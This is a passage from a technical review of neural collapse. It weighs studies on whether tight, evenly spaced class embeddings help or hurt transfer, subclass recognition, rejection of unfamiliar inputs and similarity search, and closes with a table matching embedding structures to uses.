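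The fixed simplex classifier complicates that reading. Yang and colleagues' version, which uses a squared-error loss to pull each embedding toward its class's fixed corner, transferred worst by more than 12 points. On CIFAR-100 it spaced the class means almost evenly, with an effective rank of 94.8 out of 99, but the distance between same-class embeddings was 0.61, ten times that with NONL. Even spacing therefore does not guarantee good transfer, and extreme tightness is unlikely to explain the poor result. Squared error also transferred worst in the 2020 comparison, so the form of the loss may be responsible.

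### What could explain the conflict?

Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the studies tested different kinds of transfer. They describe the earlier trade-off as a problem with transfer from broad categories to their subclasses, which they did not test themselves. But Kornblith and colleagues also tested transfer from ImageNet to smaller datasets, and the two studies share six of their eight tasks.

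The scale factors make the conflict greater. Koromilas and colleagues used a γ of 5 or 10 on ImageNet (their descriptions of the setting differ). In the 2020 sweep, transfer worsened steadily as γ fell to 12.5. By that trend, NormFace should have transferred much worse than cross-entropy at a γ of 5 or 10, but it transferred slightly better.

Tuning is a more likely explanation, because the baselines differ so much. Networks trained with cross-entropy reached 92.0% on pets and 60.3% on cars in the 2020 study, but 67.0% and 25.9% in the 2026 one. The 2026 pets score is below the 71.2% that an ImageNet classifier reaches without training on pets. Kornblith and colleagues chose among 45 penalty strengths for each linear classifier. A less thoroughly tuned classifier might score higher on embeddings that are easy to fit than on those that hold more information. The 2026 gains would then be real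 for that training procedure but weak evidence about what the embeddings contain.

Similarity between the old and new classes also affects transfer. In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues analyse a two-layer network after one gradient step. The step strengthens the direction that separates two training classes. This makes two new classes easier to tell apart if they lie on opposite sides along that direction, and harder if they lie on the same side, because the network then treats both as the same training class.

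Experiments with deeper networks mostly fit this account. A ResNet-18 trained on cars found a correct nearest neighbour for 27.0% of images of new car models, compared with 14.1% for one trained on birds. Yoo and colleagues also removed new classes that the network had assigned to the same training class as another new class. This raised the score by an average of 2.3 points more than removing the same number at random. Similarity can explain why pets were an exception in the 2020 study, but not why the two studies disagree about the same collections.

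### What class collapse erases

Class collapse means that all the embeddings of a class coincide. Suppose dogs of every breed are labeled only "dog" in the training data. If they all have the same embedding, no later layer can distinguish a spaniel from a husky.

Very tight classes can still keep this information. If the second coordinates in the four-point example shrink from ±1 to ±0.01, a new class vector (0, 100) still gives the upper and lower points logits of 1 and −1. However, small differences are easily lost in noise, and using them requires long class vectors, which weight decay penalises.

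Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, work out when contrastive training avoids collapse. They weight the supervised contrastive loss by 1 − α and a self-supervised loss by α. The self-supervised loss ignores labels and treats only altered copies of the same image as positives, so it pushes different images of a class apart.

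The threshold for α follows from a small change to collapsed classes. Assume there are K classes with n examples each, embeddings of length 1 that can move freely, and enough dimensions to space all the examples evenly. Start with every class at a corner of a regular simplex and lower all the within-class cosines by a small amount ε. The supervised pull now contributes (1 − α)γε more to the loss. But the members of each class also crowd one another less, which lowers the loss by

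γε · (n − 1)(E − 1)/(n(E + K − 1)), where E = exp(γK/(K − 1))

Spreading out pays when the saving exceeds the cost, which requires

α > (Kn + E − 1)/(n(E + K − 1))

Lee and colleagues prove that this condition is exact for the global minimum. With ten classes and many examples, α must exceed 0.55 when γ = 2, but only has to be slightly above 1/n when γ = 10. Training compares images within a batch, so in practice n is the number of images per class in the batch. With ten per class, the threshold at γ = 10 is about 0.1.

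They tested the effect on transfer by training a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and applying it to 11 other tasks:

| α | Within-class variance | Average transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.00% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.06% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.36% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.06% |

A moderate spread worked best, but nearly collapsed classes were only 1.1 points worse. Ignoring the labels altogether was 6 points worse. For transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the best variance was higher, between about 0.4 and 0.8, so no single amount of spread suits every task.

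The penalty for near-collapse may be small partly because they measured the variances at the output of the projection head, which they discarded before transfer. The embeddings underneath may have kept detail that the head removed.

### Detail in separate directions

A network can separate its classes well and still keep the differences within them if the two kinds of variation lie along different directions. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *BIOCLIP 2*. They trained an image network on 214 million pictures of organisms from about 952,000 taxa, the groups biologists use to classify living things. Training matched each image with text giving the organism's place in the biological classification, from broad groups down to species. The text did not mention age or sex.

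The researchers compared versions of the network trained on 1 million to 214 million images. With more training data, a classifier that had learned species from pictures of juveniles became better at recognising adults, and the network became better at telling juveniles from adults. Pictures of male and female birds gave similar results. Larger training sets therefore improved species recognition without removing the differences within each species.

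One explanation comes from a theorem. If the typical embeddings of different species are almost perpendicular, then near a species' typical embedding the loss penalises variation only along the directions of those typical embeddings. Variation in perpendicular directions barely changes the loss, much like movement along the invisible directions of an ordinary last layer. The measurements support this, because a smaller share of the juvenile–adult difference lay within the span of the species' typical embeddings as the training set grew.

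The embedding has far fewer dimensions than the 952,000 taxa, so no direction can be perpendicular to the differences between all of them. But the penalty gives exponentially less weight to species with less similar embeddings, so mainly the closest species limit the variation.

Gu and colleagues also trained a classifier on 10 million images with cross-entropy, and it did worse on every benchmark. This classifier learned from plain class labels instead of descriptive text, so the comparison does not show that cross-entropy erases detail. They add that a softmax over 952,000 classes is hard to optimise.

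### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Tight classes leave more empty space between them, where unfamiliar inputs can stand out. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG17 image network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They used four datasets of unfamiliar classes to test each layer on detection (recognising that an image belongs to no training class) and transfer (learning to classify the new classes). Layers with stronger collapse tended to be better at detection (a correlation of 0.77) and worse at transfer (−0.60).

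These correlations do not isolate the effect of collapse, because the later layers of a network, which are usually more collapsed, also differ from earlier ones in other ways, such as how closely they are tied to the training task.

Harun and colleagues use different layers for the two purposes. An encoder produces the embeddings for transfer, and a projector with fixed simplex weights then produces collapsed vectors for detection. To keep the encoder's embeddings apart, they scale them to length 1 and add a penalty equal to

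−average of ln(distance to the nearest other embedding in the batch)

The penalty does not use labels, and it grows without limit as two embeddings get closer together. Reducing a distance from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that embedding's term by 2.3. To detect unfamiliar images, the method adds up the exponentials of all the logits and takes the logarithm. It classifies an image as unfamiliar if the result falls below a threshold that accepts 95% of images from the training classes. Harun and colleagues report that the design does well at both detection and transfer across several network types.

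Koromilas and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a model can transfer well even if its last layer collapses. But transfer in this design uses the encoder, where training works against collapse, so the work does not show that collapsed embeddings transfer well.

Tight training classes also cannot help detect an unfamiliar input that lands inside one of them. Yoo and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is most likely to happen with close relatives of the training classes, such as a new breed of dog. Tighter classes could explain some of the sigmoid loss's modest open-set gains, but its shared thresholds could also explain them. Other detectors, including ViM, use variation that the last layer ignores, so class tightness is only one of the available signals.

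### Should classes be equally far apart?

Classes in a regular simplex are equally spaced, so the distances between them don't show which classes are alike. This suits a classifier whose classes are unrelated and whose mistakes are equally serious, but it works less well for a search system whose users want similar items when no exact match exists.

BIOCLIP 2 arranged Darwin's finches roughly by beak size, although its labels did not describe beaks. As the training set grew, freshwater fish also became easier to distinguish from other fish. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the hierarchical labels, which pull related species toward shared descriptions. Jiang and colleagues saw the same tendency in ordinary image classifiers. The network still needs a large enough gap between similar classes to tell them apart, so keeping them close together can make them easier to confuse.

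Modular addition is the clearest example of a task shaping how a network arranges its classes. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. The networks arranged both the input numbers and the class vectors in circles, using essentially two dimensions, whereas a regular simplex of the 97 possible answers would need 96.

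The network can add numbers by placing them on a circle and combining their angles. Suppose answer k is at 360k/97 degrees and input i is at 720i/97 degrees, twice the angle of answer i. Inputs 10 and 20 are then at about 74 and 148 degrees. The sum of their vectors points halfway between them, at about 111 degrees, which is the angle of answer 30.

This simplified account works for only about half of the pairs. For example, the inputs 0 and 40 lie at 0 and 297 degrees, so their sum points to 328 degrees, opposite the answer 40 at 148 degrees. The network's nonlinear layer must correct such cases. Tan and colleagues, however, treat the halfway rule as general.

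They also compare the two layouts with a penalty added to the cross-entropy. The penalty is the sum of the class-vector matrix's singular values, which corresponds to ordinary weight decay when two linear layers produce the matrix. For 97 class vectors of length 1, the penalty is 13.9 for the circle and 96.5 for the simplex, a difference of 82.6. At γ = 1, the circle's cross-entropy is 0.236 higher, so the circle has the lower total once the penalty's weight exceeds 0.236/82.6, or about 0.003.

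That threshold depends heavily on scale. At γ = 1, even the simplex gives the correct class a probability of only 2.8%. At γ = 10, the simplex reaches 99.6% but the circle reaches only 8%, because neighbouring answers on the circle are less than 4 degrees apart. The gap in cross-entropy is then 2.5, and the threshold rises to about 0.03. Many earlier studies of modular addition also found these circles. Tan and colleagues still expect a simplex when the classes are unrelated and training does not strongly favour few dimensions.

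### Which structure suits which use?

| Use | Suitable structure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the training classes | Somewhat tighter than softmax leaves them | Good, but the gains on ImageNet were at most 0.9 points |
| Relearning the training classes from limited data | Tight and well separated | Moderate: one study of nine objectives |
| Recognising new classes with frozen embeddings | Some variation left within classes | Mixed: Kornblith and colleagues support this, while Koromilas and colleagues found the best transfer with NONL |
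| Recognising new classes after full fine-tuning | Little difference between structures | Moderate: one study with eight tasks |
| Telling subclasses apart | Variation kept, ideally in directions that do not separate the main classes | Certain for complete collapse, moderate for classes that are merely tight |
| Rejecting unfamiliar inputs | Tight known classes, with unfamiliar inputs outside them | Moderate: the layer comparison cannot separate collapse from depth |
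| Searching for similar items | Related classes closer together than unrelated ones | Suggestive: mostly observations of trained networks |
| Tasks with a built-in structure | A layout that follows the structure | Strong for modular addition, limited elsewhere |
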